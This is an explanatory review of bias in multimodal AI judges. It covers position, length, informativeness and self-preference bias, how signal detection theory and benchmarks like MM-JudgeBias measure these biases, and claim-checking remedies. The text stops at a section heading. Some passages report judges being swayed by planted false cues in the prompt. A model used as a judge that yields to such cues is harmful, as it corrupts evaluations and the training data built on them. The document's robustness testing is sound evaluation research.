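# Reducing bias in multimodal AI judges: claim checking, rubrics, judge panels and trained critic models

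## What is a multimodal judge, and in what ways is it biased?

A multimodal judge is an AI model that grades other models' answers about images. It takes an instruction, an image and one or more responses, and returns a score or a preference. Developers use them because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many questions about images have no single correct answer to match against. The judge is usually a general vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) with a prompt that lists the grading criteria. Developers use its verdicts to rank models on leaderboards, filter training data and train new models, so a systematic error in the judge affects all three.

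### From a verdict to a trained model

Judging takes two main forms. In pointwise judging, the model grades one response on its own, typically on a scale of 1 to 5 or, as in *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two responses, sometimes with the option of a tie.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong verdict. A photograph shows a park bench, and the question is what the park is called. Answer A, which is correct, is that the picture does not show the name. Answer B is a specific name, supposedly inscribed on the bench. Human annotators preferred A. The judge picked B, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the image gave no way to tell.

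Suppose a developer now uses that verdict as training data. It becomes a preference label: a record that, for this image and question, B is the chosen response and A the rejected one. Many such labels together train a reward model, whose scores or preferences serve as the training signal for another model. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, set out the standard recipe. The reward model r turns an image v, a question q and an answer a into one number, and training minimises the average of

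loss = −log σ( r(v, q, chosen answer) − r(v, q, rejected answer) )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If r starts by scoring both answers equally, the loss on this pair is about 0.69. If r comes to score B two points above A, the loss falls to about 0.13. Training therefore pushes the score of the invented name up and the score of the correct answer down. In the last step, a third model generates answers, and training reinforces the ones that r scores highly. A single bad label does little harm here. Thousands of labels that err in the same direction will teach the third model to invent names.

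### Bias, random error and failure to see

Judge bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by something other than the quality being judged. Judges also make random errors, which vary from one run to the next. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured this random error by giving the same items six times to GPT-4V and Gemini, which were then the leading models of OpenAI and Google. GPT-4V gave the same verdict in more than half of the runs for 67.5% of pairwise comparisons and 61.1% of pointwise scores. Gemini did so for only 5.4% of pointwise scores. Averaging over several runs reduces random error but not bias, because bias shifts verdicts in the same direction in every run.

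A judge can also fail because it misreads the image. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated this failure from bias in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took correct responses, changed a visual detail such as a colour or a count, and asked the judge to compare the two versions. They also asked it a direct question about the image. If the judge got both wrong, they counted a perception failure. If it answered the question correctly but misranked the responses, they counted response anchoring, meaning that the verdict followed the response's text rather than the judge's own reading of the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, showed perception failures in 14.0% of comparisons and response anchoring in 16.4%. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model built for judging, the figures were 9.4% and 14.1%. Better perception alone would therefore have fixed less than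 half of these errors, though the split is approximate because a direct question points the model to the right part of the image and a comparison does not.

Another common test edits the image so that a false claim becomes true, then checks whether the verdict changes. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) show in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that an unchanged verdict is ambiguous, because the judge may be ignoring the image or may have missed the edit. In their clearest case, on 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision detected the planted visual error in the original image every time but scored zero on the editing test. They recommend running both checks together.

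Overall accuracy can hide a bias almost completely. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges the same images, questions and answers, with and without an ordinary explanation attached. With a plain justification, the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 42.4% to 29.7%. Their rejection rate for correct answers fell too, from 23.3% to 12.6%, and the two changes nearly cancelled, so that accuracy dropped by less than two points. To pull the effects apart, Cai and colleagues borrowed two quantities from signal detection theory. If W is the rejection rate for wrong answers, C the rejection rate for correct ones, and z the function that converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, then

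discriminability d′ = z(W) − z(C)

criterion c = ½ [ z(W) + z(C) ]

Explanations shifted the judges' criterion by about −0.4 on average, making them more likely to accept whatever they were judging, right or wrong. There was no clear change in their average discriminability, which is their ability to tell right from wrong.

### Five biases and one photograph

The park bench can serve to illustrate all five of the biases that matter most for multimodal judges.

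| Bias | Definition | How it would look with the park-bench photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Favouring a response because of where it stands in the prompt | The judge picks whichever answer comes first, and changes its choice when the two swap places. |
| Length bias | Favouring a response because it is longer | "No name is visible" gets a higher grade once someone pads it out to three sentences with the same content. |
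| Informativeness bias | Favouring the response that says more, even where it conflicts with the image | The invented park name beats the correct answer that no name is visible. |
| Self-preference bias | A judge's overrating of its own outputs, beyond what their quality explains | The judge gives its own caption of the bench a 9, while equally strict judges give that caption a 7. |
| Response anchoring | Following the response's text although the judge perceives the image correctly | Asked directly, the judge counts one bench, yet it passes a response that describes two. |

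Position bias is the easiest to detect, since swapping the order of the responses exposes it. While training *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) noticed that their judge chose the first response about twice as often as the second, although the correct labels were balanced. *Order Matters* (2026), a study of vision-language judges, reports a bias towards the first option that reached 15% on image sequences.

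Length bias and informativeness bias are different, but they overlap because more informative answers tend to be longer. Zou and colleagues measured informativeness bias as the judge's accuracy when the more informative answer is right minus its accuracy when that answer is wrong. For GPT-4o the difference was 59.0 points, and it was still 44.6 points when they tested only pairs of nearly equal length. Instructing a judge to ignore length would therefore leave most of its informativeness bias in place.

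Self-preference is harder to establish because a strong model may deserve the high scores it gives itself. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each judge's scores with other judges' scores for the same captions.

The original park-bench verdict shows both informativeness bias, because the judge favored Answer B for its extra detail, and response anchoring, because the judge failed to apply what it could already perceive. Anchoring can also occur without extra detail, as in the two-bench example.

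### Why images add biases that text judges lack

A multimodal judge can often reach the right verdict from the text alone, because in typical data the fluent, detailed answer is also the correct one. Kumar and colleagues use the term "visual grounding failure" for a judge that beats chance but whose scores would barely change without the image. This appears to be common. On the benchmark from the 2024 study, Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six models, the image added less than 3 points on that benchmark and less than 5 on a harder one. Judging from the text works only as long as the more detailed answer is usually correct. The more informative answer was wrong in just 32% of the 2024 pairs, and when Zou and colleagues raised that share to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, not far above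 the 50% expected from guessing.

Reward models also learn to rely on text instead of the image. Li and colleagues trained theirs with images and then withheld the images at test time. Accuracy fell by only 2.8 points on data similar to the training data. With the images present, average accuracy was 91.4% on similar data but 68.1% on preference datasets from other sources. One of the training sets shows where the shortcut comes from. Its rejected answers were good answers with hallucinations inserted, and these often added description irrelevant to the question. A model could learn to penalise irrelevant description without using the image.

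A second explanation is that the model's attention to the image falls as it writes. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens (the small units into which it divides text and images) when it produces the next one. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) found that attention to the image had largely faded after about 20% of the output. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that longer chains of reasoning moved attention from the image to the wording of the instruction. Judges usually write their analysis before their score, so Kumar and colleagues argue that the score comes when attention to the image is weakest.

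But a model that attends less to the image has not necessarily lost the information in it. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) tested this by deleting all image tokens partway through the answers of eight models. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens. Deleting the image after 50 tokens reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a visual mathematics benchmark from 72.3% to 64.6%. Deleting it after 200 tokens reduced accuracy only to 71.7%, presumably because the model had by then carried most of what it needed into its own text. However, the larger Qwen3-VL-32B still lost more than 5 points on a visual logic benchmark when the image was deleted after 200 tokens. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), showing the image again at regular intervals restored attention to it and improved reasoning, which suggests that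 late access to the image can still matter.

The models in all of these experiments were solving problems, not judging responses. A judge may well need the image for longer, since it has to check details from two responses and might reach some of them late in its analysis. Declining attention to the image therefore plausibly contributes to judge bias, but there is more direct evidence that judges can do almost entirely without the image.

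### The 2024 study and what has changed since

Chen and colleagues ran the first broad test of multimodal judges. They drew 4,414 pairs of images and instructions from 14 datasets, covering captions, mathematics, charts and other tasks, and collected about 17,000 responses from six models. Eleven models then judged the responses by scoring them from 1 to 5, comparing them in pairs, and ranking whole batches. Six of the authors supplied the human judgments. GPT-4V did best, agreeing with the humans on 77.3% of pairwise comparisons without ties and 63.6% with ties, but its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.49.

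Most of the biases found were already familiar from text judges. GPT-4V slightly favoured its own responses. LLaVA, an open model, reproduced the order "ABCD" from the prompt in 88.2% of its rankings. Lengthening an answer without changing its meaning raised its score by 0.6 points when GPT-4V was the judge and by 0.75 when Gemini was. Gemini and the open models gave most responses about 4 out of 5, a "high-score" bias that made it hard to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

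Their two early remedies had mixed results. The first asked judges to reason through three additional steps about the image and instruction before their usual analysis. This cut hallucinations in the analyses by roughly 28% to 49% on a set of hard cases but made the verdicts worse. The correlation between GPT-4V's scores and human scores fell from 0.557 to 0.299, perhaps because a mistake in an early step carried through to the verdict. The second remedy, a "vision expert system", replaced the image with a detailed written description. Compared with having no visual information, the description raised GPT-4V's scoring correlation from 0.299 to 0.435 but lowered it for all three text-only models, including GPT-3.5 (from 0.223 to 0.154). The experiments measured hallucination and agreement with humans, not whether a particular bias had shrunk.

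Later work shows that position bias is now very small in some models. Among the text judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first response's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Length bias has been more persistent. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), also on text, when humans called a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. Lee and colleagues point out that the 2024 study covered only biases inherited from text judges, and researchers have since looked at others.

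Newer models seem to make more use of the image. On Khanbayov and Kurban's editing test, where a judge that ignores the image scores 0, Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 0.70 and GPT-4o 0.43. Two of Cai and colleagues' 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became slightly better at rejecting wrong answers when these included an explanation, although Luna was swayed by explanations on a second dataset. The open models were far more vulnerable, and their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average.

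### Four remedies

Researchers have tried four main ways to reduce these biases. Claim checking splits a response into atomic visual claims, the smallest statements that can be checked against the image, and tests each one. This should counter informativeness bias and response anchoring. Zou and colleagues' similar method, BIRCH, corrects the responses against the image before comparing them. A rubric is a written set of judging criteria, called a checklist if the items are yes-or-no questions. It is meant to reduce length bias by fixing in advance what earns credit. A panel combines the verdicts of several judges into one, mainly to dilute self-preference bias, since different judges tend to favour different models. Developers can also fine-tune a critic model to evaluate other models' responses, using training examples or rewards that target a specific fault. Park and colleagues target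 response anchoring this way, and Kumar and colleagues target position bias.

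## How can a judge's bias be measured apart from its accuracy?

Developers need a measure of bias to tell whether a remedy works, and accuracy does not measure bias. For example, two judges might each compare 100 pairs of responses. Response A, which comes first in the prompt, is better in 50 pairs, and response B is better in the other 50.

| | Right when A is better | Right when B is better | Right in total | Times it picks A |
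|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 74 | 66 |
| Judge Y | 37 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 74 | 50 |

Judges X and Y both score 74%, but Judge X wrongly picks A 21 times and wrongly picks B only 5 times, while Judge Y makes 13 errors in each direction. Signal detection theory separates how well a judge tells good responses from bad ones (discriminability) from how far it leans towards one option (criterion). Counting a vote for B as a rejection of A, Judge X has a discriminability of 1.48 and a criterion of −0.54, while Judge Y has 1.29 and 0. Judge X therefore discriminates slightly better, but its lean towards A cancels the advantage. Without the lean, it would get about 77% of pairs right.

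Real judges can also become more accurate overall while rejecting fewer wrong answers, as the open model Gemma 3-27B did in the explanation tests by Cai and colleagues.

### Swapping the order of the responses

The simplest direct test is to show the judge every pair of responses twice, in opposite orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a change in the judge's preferred response when their order is reversed.

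Suppose Judges X and Y repeat the exercise with every pair reversed and lean the same way as before. Judge X is right 90% of the time when the better response comes first and 58% when it comes second, so at least 32% of its verdicts must flip. Judge Y is right 74% of the time in both orders, but up to 52% of its verdicts can still flip if its errors fall on different pairs each time. The flip rate therefore mixes position bias with random error. Separating them requires also measuring the gap in accuracy between the two orders and the share of verdicts that change when the judge sees the same prompt again.

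*ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) tests judges that compare audio clips and reports the accuracy gap. SpeechJudge's gap was 29.4 points in favour of the second clip, close to the invented figure for Judge X. Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the first clip.

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) measures how often judges reverse their verdicts when the prompt stays the same. Five judges compared 616 pairs of edited images, with both images in a pair answering the same editing request. Repeating an identical prompt reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, while swapping the images reversed up to 60.9%. Qwen3.5 had the highest rate in both tests, so random error explains only a small part of its reversals after a swap. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were much steadier, keeping the same preference after the swap in 84.6% and 89.9% of pairs.

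Many evaluators already use the swap as a safeguard and keep a verdict only if it is the same in both orders. As Huang and colleagues point out, this filters out unstable verdicts without resolving them, and a judge like Qwen3.5 would leave most pairs undecided. The test also detects only position bias and random error, so a judge that always chose the longer response would pass it.

### Changing an input and watching the score

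To detect other biases, researchers change one input and check whether the score responds as it should. Some changes should lower the score, such as removing the image that a response describes, and others should not affect it, such as slightly brightening the image. A good test includes both kinds of change, because a judge that gives every response an 8 would pass the brightness test, and a judge that scores erratically would often pass the removal test.

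MM-JudgeBias, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, measures judges' bias using 1,804 samples from 29 existing datasets, which include photographs, charts, documents, medical scans and exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three candidate questions for each image. Twelve human reviewers chose the best one and rejected any that a reader could answer without the image. Three other models wrote the responses. The judge scores each response from 1 to 10, once with the original inputs and once after one of nine changes to them. Each change is tested on about 200 samples.

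Let y be the original score and ŷ the score after the change. Where the score should fall, the measure is

Bias-Deviation = average of max(0, y − ŷ) / (y − 1), over samples with y > 1

This is the share of the possible fall that actually happened. Where the score should hold, the measure is

Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

Bias-Conformity equals 1 if the score does not move and 0 if it moves as far as it can. Higher values are better for both Bias-Conformity and Bias-Deviation. Suppose a judge gives a response 9, then 8 after the image is blacked out. Its Bias-Deviation is 1/8, or 0.125, which is poor. If the image had only been brightened slightly, the same one-point drop would give a Bias-Conformity of 0.875.

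The same score means different things on the two scales. A judge that scored at random would get about 0.30 on Bias-Deviation and 0.53 on Bias-Conformity, so a Bias-Conformity of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks. A judge that gave every response the same score would get 0 on Bias-Deviation and 1 on Bias-Conformity, for an average of 0.44 over the nine tests (five use Bias-Deviation and four use Bias-Conformity).

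Lee and colleagues tested 26 models, four of them both with and without reasoning. The table shows results for three of the general models, all with reasoning on, and the average over everything tested.

| Bias type | Change to the input | Score should | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominance | Black image | Fall | 0.912 | 0.680 | 0.192 | 0.287 |
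| Image-dominance | No question | Fall | 0.278 | 0.589 | 0.211 | 0.317 |
| Response-dominance | Black image and no question | Fall | 0.988 | 0.917 | 0.200 | 0.547 |
| Instruction-misalignment | Unrelated question | Fall | 0.982 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Image-misalignment | Unrelated image | Fall | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.296 | 0.516 |
| Detail-description | Caption of the image added to the question | Hold | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.856 |
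| Unnecessary-image | Irrelevant image added to a text-only task | Hold | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.961 | 0.905 |
| Visual-transformation | Image flipped, recoloured, sharpened and so on | Hold | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.867 | 0.835 |
| Texture-insertion | Words from the question printed on the image | Hold | 0.933 | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.874 |
| Average of the nine | | | 0.869 | 0.858 | 0.616 | 0.679 |

The judges differed most when the image was blacked out. Gemini 3 Pro withdrew nearly all the credit it could, GPT-5.1 about a fifth, and GPT-4.1 mini about a twentieth (0.049). The average of 0.287 is roughly what random scores would produce, but the judges weren't scoring at random, since most of them left the score unchanged.

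Judges also react to a wrong question far more reliably than to a wrong image (0.976 against 0.516). In one example, a response added up figures from a financial report, and Lee and colleagues replaced the report with a picture of elephants. The judge wrote that the image was unrelated but that this did not affect the task, then graded the response's internal consistency. This looks much like response anchoring. A model that does well on one test can also do badly on another. Gemini 3 Pro has one of the two best averages, yet it barely lowered its scores when the question was missing.

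Reasoning before scoring raised the average scores of five of the six models that Lee and colleagues could compare with and without it, by 0.035 to 0.077. For two Qwen models, they compared separate "Thinking" and "Instruct" versions. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.815 to 0.858. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 0.738 to 0.655, mostly because its score on the test with neither image nor question dropped from 0.913 to 0.412. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee a high score, since GPT-5.1's low scores came at its high reasoning setting.

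Forcing a judge to score a response whose image or question has been removed might exaggerate its bias, because the judge may have no sensible basis for a score. Lee and colleagues checked this by letting three judges answer "N/A". The results are more mixed than their overall figures suggest. With both image and question missing, GPT-5 mini declined to score 87% of samples and Qwen3-VL-8B (the Thinking version) declined 96%, so much of the apparent bias on that test comes from forcing a score. With only the image missing, they declined just 9% and 16%, and their Bias-Deviation on the remaining samples stayed low, at 0.12 and 0.16. The finding that judges overlook a missing image therefore holds even when they can decline to score.

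Tests in which the score should stay the same have a different weakness. Bias-Conformity does not subtract random error, so a value below 1 is not in itself evidence of bias. Huang and colleagues found that adding a caption to an edited image changed Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings for instruction-following by an average of about 1.8 points out of 10, counting increases and decreases alike. Re-saving the image as a high-quality JPEG, which changes nothing of substance, changed the ratings by almost the same amount. Without this control, the caption would have looked like a strong source of bias.

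### Errors that judges miss

MM-JudgeBias mostly alters what surrounds a response, whereas Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, altered the output being judged. They made over 4,000 altered versions of good outputs, covering 40 kinds of change. An altered answer about an image might call a red car blue, or report a 15% rise in a chart as 12%. An altered generated image might show a shadow pointing towards the light. Human annotators checked every change and marked whether it deserved a lower score or was harmless, like a paraphrase.

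Four judges then evaluated answers in three formats, each with its own definition of a missed error. In pointwise scoring, the judge misses an error if it gives the altered version the same score as the original. In pairwise judging, it sees the two versions in both orders and misses the error if it fails to pick only the original. In the third format, it has the original as a reference and misses the error if it gives the altered version a perfect score. The table gives the percentage of errors missed in answers about images. "Named criteria" means that the prompt listed dimensions such as relevance and visual grounding, and the judge gave a verdict on each.

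| Judging format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, plain prompt | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| Pointwise, named criteria | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| Pairwise, plain prompt | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Pairwise, named criteria | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| Pointwise, with a reference | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |

Every judge missed the fewest errors in pairwise judging. Generated images were harder to judge. With a plain prompt, the judges missed 46% to 55% of errors in pointwise scoring and 32% to 36% in pairwise judging. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead should be treated with some caution, because the same model wrote both the original answers and the altered ones.

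Khan and colleagues also found that judges sometimes named the error in their written justifications but left the score unchanged, especially in pointwise scoring. More reasoning reduced misses in pointwise scoring of answers about images, but in pairwise judging the low and medium reasoning settings generally did better than the high one.

With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its pointwise score for 58% of the real errors and 57% of the harmless changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro separated the two better, at 68% and 57%. These percentages count score changes in either direction, so they may understate how well the judges tell errors from harmless changes. Still, a score that changes almost as often for a paraphrase as for a mistake is a weak signal. Naming the criteria cut GPT-5.4's misses from 44% to 28%, but its scores then changed for about 72% of real errors and 72% of harmless changes,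 partly because a judge that gives several scores has more chances to change one of them.

Pairwise judging has the same problem in another form. Under the plain prompt, the four judges treated a harmless change as making no difference only 13% to 18% of the time. Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise judging with named criteria as the most reliable setup, and that advice holds when one response is worse. When two responses are equally good, pairwise judges tend to pick a winner anyway, and they must base that choice on something other than quality.

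### What is known about newer judges

MM-JudgeBias has no results for models newer than Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The most recent image-based evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three other judges on 1,196 edited images, adding 13 cues that should not affect the score. One cue, a false note in the prompt saying that previous reviewers had rated the edit very highly, raised the rating for editing quality by 0.62 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other three judges' ratings also rose.

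A small sticker placed away from the edited area lowered the same rating by 1.06 and 1.41 points. This is weaker evidence of bias, because a person might reasonably mark down a picture with a stray sticker. Huang and colleagues verified that their cues left the requested edit intact, but they acknowledge that only human ratings of both versions could separate bias from a fair penalty.

A judge's rank also depended on the measure, which a single "bias score" would have hidden. Of the five judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first for stability when the images swapped places but last for ignoring irrelevant cues. Kimi K2.5 ranked first for ignoring cues and third for stability.

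The evidence for still newer models is less direct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applied twelve bias tests, first developed for text judges, to five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The median model changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On these tests, the median 2026 model was therefore no less biased than GPT-4o, which is two years older.

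*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, found no detectable self-preference in three judges. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash each graded the same five models. GPT-5.6 Terra was the strictest, by about 2.4 points. After allowing for strictness, no judge favoured a model from its own company by more than about 1.1 points. But the judges graded against reference answers, which leaves little room for bias of any kind, so the result may not carry over to open-ended responses.

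### Why accuracy benchmarks are indirect evidence

Developers of new judges often report results on reward-model benchmarks, which measure how often a judge picks the response that humans consider better. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,250 difficult examples covering general questions about images, hallucination and complex reasoning, on which GPT-4o scored 65.4%. Studies that use this benchmark usually report both overall accuracy and an average across task categories, which stops the largest category from dominating (*BaseReward*, 2025).

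*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 expert-labelled pairs across six areas, including safety and reasoning. The best models of the time reached 72% accuracy on it. Its successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), covers "omni" reward models, which judge responses that mix text and images. Khan and colleagues group this second benchmark with studies that assess judges by their agreement with humans.

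These benchmarks are useful for choosing a judge. In the VL-RewardBench study, a judge's accuracy correlated above 0.9 with how well it could pick the best of several answers on a separate exam-style benchmark. But a judge can score higher without being less biased. Models that failed on VL-RewardBench failed mostly at basic visual perception, so a judge with better perception would score higher even if it favoured long or detailed responses as much as before.

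A judge can also score higher by becoming more biased, if its bias favours the responses that the benchmark often marks as correct. Suppose that A in the opening example is the more detailed response, and that it is better in 80 of the 100 pairs. Judge X, which leans towards A, would score about 84%, while Judge Y would stay at 74%. If A were better in only 20 pairs, Judge X would score about 64%, even though only the mix of pairs had changed. A benchmark result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the biased choice is also the correct one.

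Huang and colleagues produced this effect on purpose by falsely telling five judges that 90% of human evaluators preferred one of two images. All five agreed with humans more often when the false claim favored the image that humans had in fact preferred, and less often when it favored the other image.

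## How is a response split into visual claims and checked?

Claim checking replaces a single verdict on a whole response with many small checks against the image. A judge reading a fluent caption from start to finish may miss a wrong colour, but it should be less likely to miss it when asked only about that colour. *FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the method, which later researchers have extended and criticised. ChatGPT picked out the descriptive parts of an answer and split them into claims, and a vision-language model then verified each claim.

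### One caption, step by step

Suppose a model writes this caption for a photograph of a park:

"A wooden bench stands beside a path. Two pigeons are on the path. A red bicycle leans against the bench. It looks like a peaceful place to rest."

Everything in it is right except that the bicycle is blue.

The first step separates description from opinion. The first three sentences go on to be checked because the image can confirm or refute them. The fourth is an impression, and marking it true or false would only add noise. Jing and colleagues cut each sentence at its punctuation before labelling the pieces, because one sentence often mixes the two. In "The image features a white bird, which is likely a swan", they treat only the part before the comma as description. Nearly half of the pieces in the answers they annotated were not descriptive. ChatGPT labelled 91% of pieces correctly, and the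 small open model LLaMA-7B about 70%.

The second step splits the descriptive sentences into atomic visual claims about objects, relations, colours, counts and other attributes. The third step turns each claim into a question.

| Claim | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| There is a bench. | Is there a bench? | Yes |
| The bench is wooden. | Is the bench wooden? | Yes |
| There is a path. | Is there a path? | Yes |
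| The bench is beside the path. | Is the bench beside the path? | Yes |
| There are pigeons. | Are there pigeons? | Yes |
| There are two pigeons. | Are there two pigeons? | Yes |
| The pigeons are on the path. | Are the pigeons on the path? | Yes |
| There is a bicycle. | Is there a bicycle? | Yes |
| The bicycle is red. | Is the bicycle red? | No |
| The bicycle leans against the bench. | Does the bicycle lean against the bench? | Yes |

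Each claim has to make sense on its own, so *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) uses a splitting prompt that tells the model to replace unclear pronouns with nouns. The prompt also forbids adding ages, locations or motives that the text does not state. One of the three researchers checked 100 splits by hand. Qwen2.5-32B added nothing in 98 of them and covered every claim in 96, while Llama-3.1-8B added nothing in 95 but covered every claim in only 88. For a judge, omitting a claim is worse than adding one, because a splitter that drops the false claim "The bicycle is red" gives this caption a perfect score.

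In the fourth step, a vision-language model answers each question with the image in view. The best verifier that Jing and colleagues tested, LLaVA-1.5, matched human annotators on 85% of claims.

The last step combines the answers into a FaithScore, the number of claims accepted divided by the number checked. A perfect verifier would give this caption 9/10, or 0.9. Jing and colleagues also report the share of descriptive pieces that contain no error, which here would be 2/3. A coarser splitter might produce only five claims, including "There is a red bicycle", and the score would be 4/5. The same caption can therefore score 0.67, 0.8 or 0.9 with the same image and verifier, depending on how it is split. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) makes the same point about text. Scores for two responses are comparable only if the same splitter handled both.

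FaithScore's correlation with human ratings of faithfulness was 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the best older metric. The correlation rose to 0.58 when Jing and colleagues used claims that human annotators had corrected, so a fair part of the disagreement with human ratings comes from errors made before the claims are verified.

There is also direct evidence that splitting helps. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used an open model to choose the more truthful of two answers. Humans agreed with 96.7% of the model's choices when it checked claims one by one, and with 66.7% when it judged whole answers.

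### Asking each question several ways

A verifier's answer can depend on how someone words the question, and many models say "yes" too readily. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, address both problems with a method called TACO. It uses a language model to write several paraphrases of each question, such as "Is the bicycle red?" and "Does the picture show a red bicycle?", and puts all of them to the vision-language model. The majority answer wins, and TACO attaches a confidence to it in one of two ways:

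self-consistency = share of the n paraphrases that received the majority answer

self-confidence = (1/n) × sum of the model's probabilities for the majority answer, over the paraphrases that received it

Suppose the model answers "no" to four of five paraphrases, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and "yes" to the fifth. Self-consistency is 4/5, or 0.8. Self-confidence is 3.0/5, or 0.6, because it weights each "no" by its probability. Self-confidence usually worked better, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. Answers to the paraphrases also disagreed more on questions that the model got wrong.

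TACO was built to correct answers rather than grade them. In its final step, a language model rewrites the response using the verified claims, but a judge could use the same verification steps. On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, TACO reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with a hallucination from 49.5% to 28.8%. Coverage of the objects in the image also fell, from 51.1% to 49.0%.

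The effect on yes-bias was less even. On HallusionBench, a set of adversarial questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" 12 percentage points too often without TACO and at most 2 points too often with it. CogVLM2 went from 17 points too many to 7 or 8 too few, so paraphrasing replaced one bias with a smaller one in the opposite direction. CogVLM2 also became slightly less accurate on the simplest set of questions about whether an object is present. Both models are old, and these results don't show how much a 2026 model would gain from paraphrasing. Paraphrasing also adds computation, since checking the ten claims about the park with five paraphrases each takes 50 answers.

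### Locating a description instead of splitting it

In *Seeing is Believing*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticize both steps of the FaithScore procedure. They argue that splitting a response into claims is resource-intensive and passes errors on to the verifier, and that yes-or-no verification is itself biased and gives no reasons. Their alternative, VBackChecker, takes a whole description and tries to find what it describes in the image.

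If the model finds a match in the image for "a red bicycle leaning against the bench", it outputs a success marker, and a decoder outlines the matching pixels. If not, it outputs a rejection marker and explains the conflict, for example that the bicycle is blue. Guo and colleagues trained the model on 300,000 correct descriptions and 500,000 with deliberately added errors, and gave the two markers extra weight in the training loss.

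They then tested it on 3,000 descriptions from 18 models. Human annotators had marked each description as true or false. The last two columns below come from applying the signal detection formulas given earlier to their results. A positive criterion means a tendency to reject descriptions, and a negative one means a tendency to accept them.

| Checker | False descriptions caught | True descriptions accepted | Discriminability | Criterion |
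|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithScore | 75.3% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| VBackChecker | 64.1% | 60.9% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 31.4% | 93.9% | 1.06 | −1.02 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 53.8% | 81.6% | 1.00 | −0.40 |

The results support the claim that judges are biased, though the direction varies. FaithScore rejected more than half of the true descriptions, while GPT-4o accepted most of the false ones when asked for only a verdict. Asking GPT-4o to explain itself reduced its bias by more than half but barely changed how well it told true descriptions from false ones. VBackChecker has almost no bias in either direction, but it is only slightly better than FaithScore at telling true from false, and clearly worse than GPT-4o. Its training images also come from the same collection as the test images, which may inflate its results.

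Checking a response without splitting it into claims does not remove the effect of length either. VBackChecker accepted 76% of true descriptions of one to five words, but only 51% of those with 21 to 30 words. For even longer true descriptions, it accepted between 56% and 60%.

### How the combining rule brings length bias back

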